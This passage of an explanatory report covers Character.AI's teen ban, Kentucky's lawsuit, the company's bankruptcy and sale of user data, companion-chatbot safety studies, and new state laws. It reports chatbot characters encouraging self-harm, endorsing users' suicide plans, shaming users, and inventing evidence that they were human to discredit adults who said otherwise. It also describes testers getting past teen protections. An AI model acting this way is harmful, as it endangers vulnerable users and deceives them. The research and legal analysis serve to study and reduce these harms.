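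Character.AI replaced open-ended chat for teenagers with Stories, in which they choose characters and a scenario and then guide the plot through set choices. The format gives teenagers less room to confide in a character and less of the long private exchange in which Sewell's attachment grew, but it doesn't necessarily make the content milder. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed six weeks after the ban, alleges that Stories showed users under 18 explicit and romantic relationships and violence.

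The ban also depends on identifying who is under 18. Character.AI combined its own age-estimation model with tools from Persona, a company that verifies identities. An estimate of age can be wrong in both directions. Suppose that a million accounts claim to belong to adults and 50,000 of them actually belong to minors. A model that detects 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults would have these results:

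- 0.90 × 50,000 = 45,000 minors lose access to open-ended chat.
- 0.10 × 50,000 = 5,000 minors keep it.
- 0.05 × 950,000 = 47,500 adults have to prove their age.

In this invented example, the company would challenge more adults than children. A stricter setting could catch some of the remaining 5,000, but it would also annoy even more paying customers.

Kentucky alleges that children could still easily reach open-ended chat by giving a false date of birth. If so, the age checks were failing at the task the ban most depended on. The allegation does not establish how many children got through, and six weeks is a short time to judge a new system.

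Character.AI fell from more than 20 million monthly users in late 2024 to about 12 million active users when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Mint. By registered age, minors hold about a tenth of its American accounts. If they were also a tenth of the 20 million, losing all of them would explain only 2 million of the 8 million decline. Either many adults also left, or many of those who left were children who had registered as adults.

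In 2026, the company announced further measures, which Giella summarises as help in finding mental-health support, stronger monitoring of conversations and a way to block other users. A reporter tried the site that October and could not reproduce the behaviour Kentucky alleged (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). One person's informal test is weak evidence that the site had become safe, because harmful replies could be rare or appear only after weeks of conversation.

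### What Kentucky alleges

Kentucky was the first state to sue Character.AI, according to LEX 18's *Kentucky becomes first state to sue AI chatbot company over child safety*. The state's attorney general, Russell Coleman, filed the case in Franklin Circuit Court on 8 January 2026 against the company and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. He did not name Google as a defendant. A Google spokesman repeated that Google had played no role in developing Character.AI's products.

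The state blacked out many specific allegations in the first public version. Coleman filed an unredacted version on 7 October, five days before the company's bankruptcy. Reuters' account in The Straits Times describes exchanges that Kentucky dates to 2025. One character insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance and recommended starvation. Another encouraged a user who was considering self-harm. In March 2025, a user reported by email to Character.AI's help centre that a character had mocked their mental illness and urged them to kill themselves.

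If users received these replies in ordinary use, the pop-ups and filters failed badly. Reuters cautions that the circumstances of the chats are unclear. The state alleges that at least some of the people involved were children. The birthdays on the accounts matter because users listed as adults would not have been talking to the teenage model. What the characters' creators wrote also matters, because a creator who asks for a bully may be responsible for some of the insults. Some teenagers also deliberately provoke characters for fun. But a platform should not encourage self-harm when a user says they are considering it, whatever the persona.

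Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters about the unredacted filing. It has said it prioritises users' safety, and it disputed the states' wider description of its safety practices, according to Ryan.

Coleman also argues that the founders knew the product was dangerous when they released it. He cites Google's refusal to release LaMDA and an earlier chatbot, Meena. He points out that the founders had endorsed safety goals for LaMDA in February 2022 that they had not met when they launched Character.AI that September. He quotes a 2023 interview in which Shazeer said the plan was to "launch as fast as we can".

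Coleman says the founders left Google after a Google engineer claimed in June 2022 that LaMDA was sentient, but they had left in November 2021. They could still have considered that controversy before they launched Character.AI. The other evidence suggests that they knew people could become attached to conversational models and that they valued speed. It does not show that they knew characters would encourage children to harm themselves. The March 2025 email is better evidence of specific knowledge, because a user told the company what a character had written. The company's response to it would matter more than the founders' remarks about speed.

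### Kentucky's legal claims

Kilpatrick's *Kentucky Enforcement Action Against Character .AI* lists five claims:

1. The company engaged in unfair, deceptive and dangerous practices.
2. It unfairly collected and exploited children's data.
3. It violated the Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act.
4. It violated privacy protections in Kentucky's statutes and constitution.
5. It unjustly enriched itself.

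For the first claim, Kentucky can argue that the company promised safety and failed to provide it. Like Pennsylvania, it doesn't have to show that a particular conversation caused a death. The third claim may cover very little past conduct because the data protection act took effect only a week before Coleman sued.

Coleman's claims cover how Character.AI built its models as well as what its characters wrote. He accuses the company of "retroactively repurposing user data" to fine-tune its language model and of hiding how it used children's data, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*. What a child confided to one character may therefore have helped train the model behind others.

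Coleman also anticipates a defence under Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. Like Garcia, he argues that the model's replies are the company's own content because it has "full control" over the model's design, training and filters. He adds that the company creates characters itself to follow demand and promote the site. The claim that the content is the company's own is stronger for replies than for greetings and descriptions, which users often write. "Full control" is an overstatement because many of Character.AI's models came from other firms. However, the company chose to use those models and could filter their replies.

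Kentucky is seeking $2,000 per count and an order against future deceptive practices, according to Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026). The total penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted one for each of 5,000 children, the penalty would be $10 million. No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true.

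### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises its debts or sells its business. Colin Adams, the chief executive, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News.

The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which Mint attributes to the high cost of computing and AI specialists. With 12 million active users, that was about 70 cents per user per month. Most people used the service for free, and every reply cost money to generate, so heavy use increased the losses unless it led to subscriptions or advertising revenue.

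Legal trouble added to these costs, but it is unclear how much. The company had settled with five families, was defending suits by Kentucky and Pennsylvania, and faced investigations in several other states and abroad. It told the court that it hoped to resolve all the claims together through the bankruptcy. A company with these losses would have needed new money even without the lawsuits, so the bankruptcy is poor evidence that lawsuits alone can close a dangerous service.

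In September 2025, Disney sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter for using its copyrighted characters without permission. According to the passage that Kentucky quotes, Disney also complained that some of the chatbots were "sexually exploitive and otherwise harmful and dangerous to children". Character.AI said it had removed the characters.

A year later, in October 2026, Disney appointed Karandeep Anand, who had run Character.AI before Adams, as its chief technology officer. Disney also agreed to hire at least 60 Character.AI employees, most of the remaining workforce, at a combined cost of about $60 million a year, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* (2026). If Character.AI had been paying them similar amounts, their departure would cut its costs by $5 million a month, more than half of its monthly losses. But it would also leave a new owner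 with few of the people who knew how the models and filters worked.

### The auction

Character.AI offered its assets in two parts. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the technology, including safety systems. The licence is non-exclusive, so the platform's new owner can use the same technology.

The second part was the platform, with its brand, apps, models and users. The first bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company created on 13 November, a day before Character.AI selected it. It offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some of Character.AI's obligations. As the "stalking-horse" bidder, it set the minimum price others had to beat and would have received $350,000 if someone else had won. Character.AI asked to keep the bidder's financial backer secret. The judge agreed to approve the bidder only after a court filing named the backer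 as an affiliate of the investment firm Octave, as Russ (2026) reports in *Character.AI's Ch. 11 Bidder OK'd After Identity Revealed*.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA. Character.AI values the whole bid, including its non-cash parts, at more than $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) also names Immersive Holdings LLC as the backup buyer.

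### The dispute over users' chats

A coalition of attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale on 20 November. The platform's records cover more than 21 million American accounts, of which over 2.1 million have a registered age under 18. The records include chats, internet addresses and the risk ratings that Character.AI gave to accounts it had flagged. The attorneys general are most concerned about sexual chats with minors and chats in which people disclosed medical problems, self-harm, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders.

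According to Infobae (2026), the states object that the purchase contract would not require the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. They also fear the buyer could resell the records.

Users could reasonably have understood Character.AI's privacy promises in different ways. Its privacy policy lets it disclose information during a sale of the company, but another notice on its website says "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The US Trustee, the government official who oversees bankruptcy cases, objected to this ambiguity. The court then ordered the appointment of an independent privacy ombudsman, according to Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

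Character.AI replied that this "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It says the records have to move with the platform so that users can keep their characters and chat histories, and that under-18s' accounts and data will not be transferred. Losing the chats would be a real loss for an adult who has spent years on a story. Leaving out the under-18 accounts meets one of the states' main demands, but it doesn't cover everything children may have left on the platform.

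| Records and models | Would the buyer receive them? |
|---|---|
| Accounts registered to under-18s, and their chats | No, according to the company |
| Chats by children who registered as adults | Probably, unless the company has identified them as minors |
| Chats that a user wrote as a minor before turning 18 | Unclear |
| Adults' chats about sex, health or self-harm | Yes, unless the court excludes them |
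| Models that may have learned from minors' chats | Yes, unless the court excludes them |

It is also unclear what will happen to characters that teenagers published. Adults may have long conversations with a character whose creator was 15, and removing the creator's data could remove that character's text.

Models trained on the chats are harder to deal with than the chats themselves, because deleting a conversation does not undo the changes that training on it made to the model's internal numbers. A model can also sometimes reproduce personal information from its training data. The states have therefore asked the court to exclude models trained on the most sensitive chats, Jones reports. They point to settlements in which the Federal Trade Commission required companies to destroy such models. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy models built with data from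 children under 13. Everalbum, a photo app, had to destroy models trained on its users' biometric data.

Those companies had agreed to settle charges over how they obtained or used the data. No court has decided that Character.AI trained its models unlawfully. The company told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where its training data came from, and Jones argues that the judge should pause the sale until someone has examined them. A pause would be costly for a company losing $2 million a week, but examining the records would be much harder after the models were sold.

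### What would bind a new owner

The ban on open-ended chat for under-18s is Character.AI's own policy. In October, the attorneys general warned that the limits on minors are voluntary and incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Character.AI says the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, is "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of the platform. Despite this public assurance, the buyer could later change its mind, and it would have a financial reason to do so if readmitting teenagers brought in more users.

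In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI asks to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows. People with claims over past conduct would then generally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds, not from the new owner. The two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash, less than the $50 million to $100 million the company estimated it owed. An order that Kentucky won against the old company would not necessarily bind the new one, so the state might have to sue again.

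A new owner that deceived consumers in Kentucky could face a new lawsuit, and it would still have to follow the companion-chatbot statutes of the states where it operates. But these laws set minimum requirements and may not require everything Character.AI chose to do, such as excluding minors from open-ended chat.

The attorneys general argue that the law also restricts the sale itself. *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information* (Athrappully, 2026) quotes them as telling the court, "Bankruptcy does not suspend the law that governs this protected data." They rely on a federal statute that requires a bankrupt company to manage its property according to state law, and on the federal children's privacy law, which generally requires a parent's consent before a company discloses data about a child under 13. In their view, Character.AI cannot transfer the platform without the safeguards that state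 law requires.

Judge Brendan Shannon could preserve the present rules most directly by writing them into the order approving the sale. He could require the buyer to keep minors out of open-ended chat, follow the existing privacy policy and honour requests to delete data. These conditions might lower the price and leave less for creditors, including injured users, but they would bind the buyer from its first day of ownership.

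Shannon's court scheduled the sale hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company hoped to complete both sales by about 31 December. On 3 December, the attorneys general and the privacy ombudsman asked to delay the hearing by seven days, as Geoghegan (2026) reports in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*. No ruling on the delay or on either sale had appeared by 5 December.

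## Experiments that compare characters and platforms

The lawsuits ended before any court could order a harmful conversation to be rerun with a different character or model. Researchers outside the companies have tried parts of that experiment. They put the same questions to many characters, or have a program repeatedly play the same troubled user, and then score the replies.

### Dangerous questions on 16 platforms

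Wei and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, covering 16 popular character platforms, including Character.AI, JanitorAI and Chub AI. On each platform, they tested the 100 most popular characters and 100 others picked at random from the default listing. They used 5,000 questions from SALAD-Bench, a public collection of requests that could lead a chatbot to give a harmful answer, in 16 categories such as fraud, defamation and adult content. Each character answered 50 questions, each in a new chat, so each group of 100 characters covered all 5,000. A separate program rated every answer from 1 to 5, and answers rated 3 or more counted as unsafe.

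The platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions on average, with rates from just under 39% for LoveScape to 80% for Joyland. Ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 17.7%, and all were below 25%.

The gap was widest on questions that invited stereotypes or false beliefs. The general-purpose models gave almost no unsafe answers to these, while the typical platform gave them about 60% of the time. Even where the platform was supposed to prevent adult content, characters not meant to produce it failed 46% of the adult-content questions on average.

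The general-purpose models received the questions without a character to play, so the 47-percentage-point gap combines the effects of the persona, the platform's model and everything else the platform adds. Wei and colleagues could not test how much of the gap comes from role-play fine-tuning, because the platforms do not share their models.

The questions also have little in common with the conversations in the lawsuits. None of the 16 categories is specifically about self-harm or emotional dependence, and the questions ask for things like a criminal plan in the first message, while a teenager may have talked to a character for months. Wei and colleagues used short, direct questions to make it easy to see which input caused a failure, and they suggest testing longer conversations next.

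### Simulated users in a suicidal crisis

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (a Singaporean regulator) and the research organisation FAR.AI tested longer conversations. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes their test, MIRROR-Eval. A language model played six suicidal users, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. Each user had two versions, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with an explicit plan. The team ran each version ten times on each of eight chatbots, which gave 960 conversations of 20 turns each.

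Liao and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.4, to check every reply for nine harmful behaviours, or "red flags", such as agreeing that the user's situation is hopeless, shaming the user or presenting suicide as peaceful. They classed a conversation as high-intensity harm if it contained at least five red flags, and a single reply could contain more than one.

| Chatbot | Conversations with high-intensity harm |
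|---|---|
| Character.AI, Therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, Bully | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, Friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Grok did worse than Replika, even though Grok is a general-purpose assistant and the team used it in its default mode. Chatbots without a companion persona can evidently also respond badly to suicidal users. Even the safest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, each produced at least one red flag in nearly half of their conversations.

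The general-purpose models referred users to a crisis service in 82.9% of conversations about suicidal thoughts and 96.7% of those about a suicide plan, compared with 5.4% and 17.9% for the Character.AI characters and Replika combined. The judge worked from transcripts, which may not have included any helpline pop-up that appeared outside the chat.

The Character.AI characters also recognised the risk less often as it grew. Depending on the character, they fully recognised it in 62% to 88% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, but in only 17% to 28% of those about a plan. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations but still had one of the highest rates of harm.

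Liao and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether the failures come from system prompts, training, product design or other controls. They tested finished products and could not switch any of these off.

Relying on one judge is another weakness. The judge, GPT-5.4, may favour replies that resemble its own, such as those from GPT-5.5, which is also an OpenAI model. Favouritism cannot explain the whole ranking, since Claude, a rival company's model, did best. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the red flags, but their review did not check whether GPT-5.4 applied them correctly. Only two-thirds of the experts agreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", which the team then revised. This red flag also increased the most on the companion apps once the user had a plan, from about two per conversation to nearly six.

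The simulated users spoke a mix of languages common in Singapore, including Singlish, the local form of English. Models trained mainly on American or European text may respond differently to users elsewhere. The ranking also applies to the products as they were in mid-2026, and companies change them without notice.

### Differences between characters on one platform

Both studies compared characters on the same platform, which removes some of the differences between companies. In the test by Wei and colleagues, chance alone would have given characters different scores, because each answered only 50 questions. If every character on a platform had a true unsafe rate of 65%, the standard deviation of their scores would be

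√(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.07

or seven percentage points. On all 16 platforms, the scores did not fit the pattern that chance would produce, so the characters really did differ. But a single character's score could easily be ten points too high or too low.

To find which traits were associated with unsafe answers, the researchers subtracted each platform's average score from its characters' scores, then compared groups of characters across all the platforms.

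| Characters described as | Average difference from their platform's unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| Villains, sex workers or members of a criminal group | More than 15 points higher |
| Cruel, vain or corrupt | About 13 points higher |
| The user's enemy | 8 points higher |
| The user's friend | 4 points lower |
| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic | About 10 points lower |

Safety scores differed little by a character's race or between male, female and non-binary characters. Characters with conventional jobs tended to give safer answers, while those with abrasive personalities tended to give less safe ones. It would therefore be hard to predict how safe the answers of Ms Harrow, the strict teacher, would be.

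A creator would want some of these differences. But villains and criminals also gave advice that could help with real crimes, which the story doesn't require. A program could identify the less safe characters fairly well from their combined traits.

The comparison can't show that changing one word in a profile would change the answers. Traits tend to occur together, so a cruel character is often also a criminal and an enemy. Child characters had some of the safest scores, but they were never allowed to produce adult content. Another language model assigned the traits based on each character's public text, which seldom includes the full definition.

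Popular characters were less safe than random ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight of these. The largest gaps were about ten percentage points. Wei and colleagues suggest that strict safety measures may make characters less appealing, which would give platforms a reason to avoid such measures. The random characters came from each platform's default listing, which may already favour characters that attract users, so the gap between popular and obscure characters could be larger than the one measured.

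Liao and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison on Character.AI, because the Therapist, the Bully and the Friend all ran on the platform's default model. The totals were close, with high-intensity harm in 111 of 120 conversations for the Therapist and 102 for the Friend. If the two were equally harmful, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in fifteen. The five-flag threshold also hides differences among the worst chatbots. The companion apps averaged 15 red flags per conversation, so one character could produce twice as many as another and both would still count as high-intensity.

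The kind of harm differed much more than the amount. These are the average numbers of red flags per conversation:

| Behaviour | User's situation | Bully | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaming the user | Suicidal thoughts | 4.60 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Affirming hopeless beliefs | Suicidal thoughts | 1.35 | 1.93 | 3.62 |
| Affirming hopeless beliefs | Suicide plan | 2.17 | 4.28 | 2.32 |
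| Endorsing or assisting the plan | Suicide plan | 0.95 | 2.13 | 1.40 |
| All red flags | Suicide plan | 19.7 | 21.2 | 17.9 |

The Bully mostly shamed users who had suicidal thoughts. Once a user had a plan, the Friend was at least as dangerous, because it supported the plan. It told an elderly widow that her preparations were sensible and even beautiful. In another conversation, a content filter interrupted the Friend only after 18 turns, and its harmful replies resumed in the next turn.

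When a simulated user, a middle-aged man, mentioned suicidal thoughts, the Therapist character mocked his drinking and told him that his family was disappointed in him. Liao and colleagues suggest that the label "Therapist" may have made the user more trusting, but a simulated user cannot show whether a real person would have trusted the character.

The test used only one character of each type, so the results may reflect how these three creators wrote their characters rather than friend, bully and therapist characters in general. It also lacked a blank character on the same model, so it can show how the three personas differed, but not how much harm the model would have done without a persona.

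### Support for the wrong things

Chatbot characters can give harmful replies without being openly hostile. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) chose two neutral Character.AI characters, "Boyfriend" and "Arranged Girlfriend", over the platform's toxic partners and bullies, which could have inflated the results. A language model played nine vulnerable users, including people with depression, post-traumatic stress and eating disorders. In 25 scenarios, these users made some small talk to establish a history and then raised risky subjects such as skipping meals, drinking to cope or sharing bank details.

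The two Character.AI characters gave harmful replies in 35.7% of 1,586 exchanges, and Replika did so in 15.2% of 1,674. The most dangerous exchanges were those in which a user announced or asked for help with something risky and the chatbot responded with sympathy or agreement. These supportive replies were harmful 60.3% of the time on Character.AI and 71.8% of the time on Replika. In one exchange, a user with an eating disorder planned to restrict food the next day, and Replika praised her self-awareness and promised to support the plan.

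Replika's results varied widely by subject. It gave no harmful replies in the scenarios about anxiety, but 62.5% of its replies were harmful in two of the scenarios about eating disorders. It also gave no harmful replies in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts, which is hard to reconcile with its 76.7% rate of high-intensity harm in MIRROR-Eval.

The results may differ partly because the first study counts harmful replies and the second counts conversations. If each reply had a 35.7% chance of being harmful, regardless of what came before it, a conversation with 20 replies would contain at least five harmful ones 89% of the time, close to MIRROR-Eval's results for Character.AI. The same calculation for Replika's 15.2% gives only 18%, so the counting method cannot explain all of the difference. Liao's team also allowed several red flags per reply and tested only suicidal users.

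The labels are another source of uncertainty. Juneja and Lomidze used GPT-5 to label replies as harmful or harmless, and it agreed with human labels on 86.8% of 250 Replika exchanges. But about 85% of Replika's replies were harmless by the study's count, so if the 250 exchanges were typical, labeling every reply harmless would have matched the human labels almost as often. The broad difference between risky and ordinary subjects is probably real, but the exact percentages are less reliable. The study also tested only two of Character.AI's 18 million characters, so the gap between Character.AI and Replika may partly reflect which two the researchers chose.

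Human testers had already found chatbots too willing to please. For *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), Common Sense Media worked with mental-health experts at Stanford University to test Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other products. The testers easily obtained sexual role-play and harmful advice, and they got past Character.AI's protections for teenagers. Egypt Independent reported that a Character.AI character discussed sex with a test account with a stated age of 14. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told reporters that companions may put agreeing with users ahead of steering them away from harm.

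The group rated these products "Unacceptable" for anyone under 18. Its tests show that these failures could happen, but it reported no rates, and the testers were looking for problems. It also supported bills to restrict the products, so it was not neutral. Character.AI has since barred under-18s from open-ended chat, one of the group's main recommendations.

Common Sense Media also found that companions claimed to be real and to have feelings. Some characters in ParentsTogether Action's test went further and made up evidence that they were human, then cast doubt on adults who said otherwise. This undermines the people who could correct the false claim, which goes beyond agreeing with the user.

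### Training a model to play a role

The comparisons of finished products cannot separate the effects of a platform's training from those of the rest of its software. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, controlled the training. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned 95 copies, each to play a different role, such as the film villain Freddy Krueger or the physicist Stephen Hawking. They sent the copies a standard set of 520 harmful requests and counted the refusals.

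The original model refused 98.5% of the requests, and the role-playing copies refused 74.8% on average. Put differently, the original answered about 8 of the 520 and a typical copy answered about 131. The role mattered a great deal:

| Role | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Queen Catherine | 94.0% |
| Stephen Hawking | 88.9% |
| Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast* | 44.7% |
| Freddy Krueger | 23.5% |

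This is the clearest evidence that learning a role can weaken safety training, because the researchers knew exactly what had changed. But any fine-tuning can weaken safety training, even when the text is harmless, and the study did not include copies trained on ordinary text for comparison, so some of the average drop may have nothing to do with role-play. Fine-tuning alone is a weaker explanation for the difference between the Queen Catherine and Freddy Krueger copies, since both had the same kind of training.

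The size of the drop also depended on the original model. In a smaller test with ten roles, refusals fell from 99.0% to 88.2% for the Qwen model and from 99.4% to 93.1% for Google's Gemma. None of the models had more than nine billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so larger models may behave differently. A modified training method kept the Llama copies' refusals at 92.5% over the same ten roles, so role-play does not have to reduce safety this much.

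Creators on Character.AI add text to a shared model rather than fine-tuning their own. Zhao and colleagues also tried putting a role description into the model's instructions without further training, and this made the model better at playing roles. They measured refusals only after also adding instructions to behave unsafely, which lowered the refusal rate from 91.4% to 63.3% on another set of requests. That result does not show the effect of the role description alone. A refusal rate also does not measure whether the model would notice a lonely or suicidal user.

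### People who used characters for a week

These experiments all score what chatbots write. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happened to people who used chatbots. They first interviewed 16 adults in Australia about role-play companions. One said that talking to a character was calming but that they later felt bad about preferring it to people.

The team then built its own version of Character.AI, using public information about 500 popular characters and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the model. For seven days, 102 adults chatted with characters of their choice and reported their mood three times a day, then stopped for seven days. They completed a standard depression questionnaire at the start, after the first week and at the end.

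Mood tended to rise during each day's chats. Depression scores fell during the week of use among 23 people who began with high levels of depression, loneliness and anxiety, and among 10 with milder distress. The milder group's scores rose again after people stopped chatting. Deng and colleagues interpret this as short-term relief that hides a longer-term decline.

The evidence for a rebound is weak because it comes from only ten people and the reported statistics do not match. The paper reports a p-value of 0.040, but the accompanying Z of 1.05 would normally correspond to a p-value of about 0.29, meaning the result could easily be due to chance. The improvement in the first week is also uncertain. People who start a study with unusually high depression scores tend to score lower the next time, whatever they do in between. Everyone in the study used the characters, so there was no comparison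 group for estimating the size of this effect.

Users' moods improved after chats with mentors and supportive friends in all four groups. After chats with romantic partners and antagonists, the change ranged from a slight fall to a large improvement. The characters may not explain these differences, because participants chose their own, and someone in a bad mood may prefer an antagonist. The MIRROR-Eval results are also a reason not to treat a better mood as proof of safety, since the Friend character was warm towards users while it endorsed their plans.

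The researchers flagged about 17% of the 17,305 exchanges for harassment, violence, sexual content, hate or self-harm. The mentally healthiest group had the highest share, at 24%, compared with 6% to 11% in the other three, so flagged content was a poor sign of who was struggling. Most of the healthiest group's flagged exchanges involved violence or harassment, which are common in fiction.

Deng and colleagues excluded people who were under 18, had serious mental-health conditions or were in psychiatric treatment. These limits protected participants, since no experiment could ethically assign a suicidal teenager to a character like the ones in the lawsuits, but they also left out many of the people most at risk.

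## Laws and regulators' actions since the first lawsuits

New York's first law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both states passed stricter laws in 2026, while Congress debated several bills. The state laws impose duties on companies that offer chatbots to the public. They create no specific duties for people who write characters, and they mostly don't cover companies that only develop the underlying model.

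### California's SB 243

California's *Senate Bill No. 243*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. It excludes bots used only for customer service or productivity, video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants. The law would not cover a custom GPT that checks spreadsheets, but it would probably cover "Virtual Sweetheart". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that the law's scope is uncertain for general-purpose chatbots.

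The duties fall on the "operator", meaning a person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. Character.AI is an operator, but the user who created Ms Harrow is not, because she supplied only two lines of text and does not run a platform. A developer that licenses a model to Character.AI is not an operator either. Meta is one because it runs its own platform as well as developing the model. A hobbyist who downloaded a character card and put it on a public website could also become an operator.

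An operator must tell users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. The operator also may not offer a chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details. In mid-2025, Chai told such users that their message was inappropriate, which would not meet the referral requirement. But the Friend character that endorsed a suicide plan in MIRROR-Eval could have kept talking while the platform displayed a notice that did meet it.

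When operators know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or saying that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct. The last requirement does not clearly cover written role-play, which made up most of the sexual conversations in the lawsuits. A child who registered with a false birthday gets none of these protections unless the operator knows the child's real age.

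From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued, and describe their protocols. A high number could mean that many users are in distress or that the company detects distress well. The reports need not include how often characters encouraged self-harm, a figure that would be more useful.

Someone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The text does not define how to count violations, so if an operator missed the reminder in 50 long sessions, the minimum could be $1,000 or $50,000.

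An earlier draft of SB 243 required regular outside audits and restricted unpredictable rewards, which can encourage compulsive use, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Late amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting, which led some supporters to drop their backing, according to a later California Legislature analysis. Hours after signing SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*. The vetoed bill would have barred companies from offering chatbots to minors unless they could ensure the chatbots would not engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm.

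### Adam's Law

A year later, Newsom accepted much tighter rules by signing SB 1119, or Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, which has denied causing his death. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

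The new law replaces SB 243's duties towards users known to be minors. Operators must determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. By default, a child's account will have no push notifications and no lasting memory of conversations, with some exceptions on memory for 16- and 17-year-olds. Use will stop after one hour at a time or two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

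Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from:

- expressing or simulating romantic interest in a child
- claiming to be human or to have emotions
- discouraging a child from taking health or safety concerns to a professional or suitable adult
- encouraging a child to hide their use of the chatbot.

These rules address the conduct alleged in the lawsuits much more directly than a disclaimer does. They apply whether the behaviour comes from the model or from the creator's definition of the persona.

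The law is harder to apply to a catalogue of characters. Operators must assess the risks before they offer a "new or substantially modified" companion chatbot. If every character counts as a separate chatbot, Character.AI would need hundreds of thousands of assessments a day. If the chatbot is the shared system behind them, one assessment might cover all the characters but miss the most dangerous ones. The definition of an operator covers a person who makes a companion chatbot available, which, read literally, might include someone who publishes a character. That reading is unlikely to prevail, because creators cannot check ages, limit use or set up parental controls.

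Independent audits begin by January 2029. Operators must send a summary of each audit to the state's attorney general and publish a high-level version. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from this reporting until 2032. Given the low winning bid for Character.AI's platform, its new owner would almost certainly qualify for the exemption but would still need the audits. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can sue under some of the provisions.

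California's SB 1119 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties start on 1 July. The bill also deletes the old duties towards minors (CalMatters, *SB 1119*, 2026). Unless the final text delays that deletion too, California's children could lose the three-hour reminder six months before the new protections begin.

### New York's two laws

New York's first companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to DeFiore's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Like SB 243, it requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Its disclosure rule is broader because it covers all users, including adults. According to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1702* (2026), at the start of an interaction and every three hours, users must get a notice that they are not communicating with a human. The notice at the start need not appear more than once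 a day.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law on 28 October 2026. It bans "unsafe" companion features for minors and requires companies to check users' ages before offering those features to adults. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), a printed version of the bill, lists twelve such features. They include suggesting that the chatbot is a human character, implying that it has a personal relationship or an authority role with the user, expressing personal opinions, using flattery, promoting self-harm, and encouraging secrecy.

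Under the bill, the Ms Harrow persona's first reply to a 15-year-old, "A bus is not an excuse. Sit down", would be illegal because it presents her as a human teacher with authority over the user. The bill exempts customer service and technical help but not fiction, so it would rule out most role-play with minors, including harmless stories. It may also cover the guided Stories that Character.AI offers teenagers.

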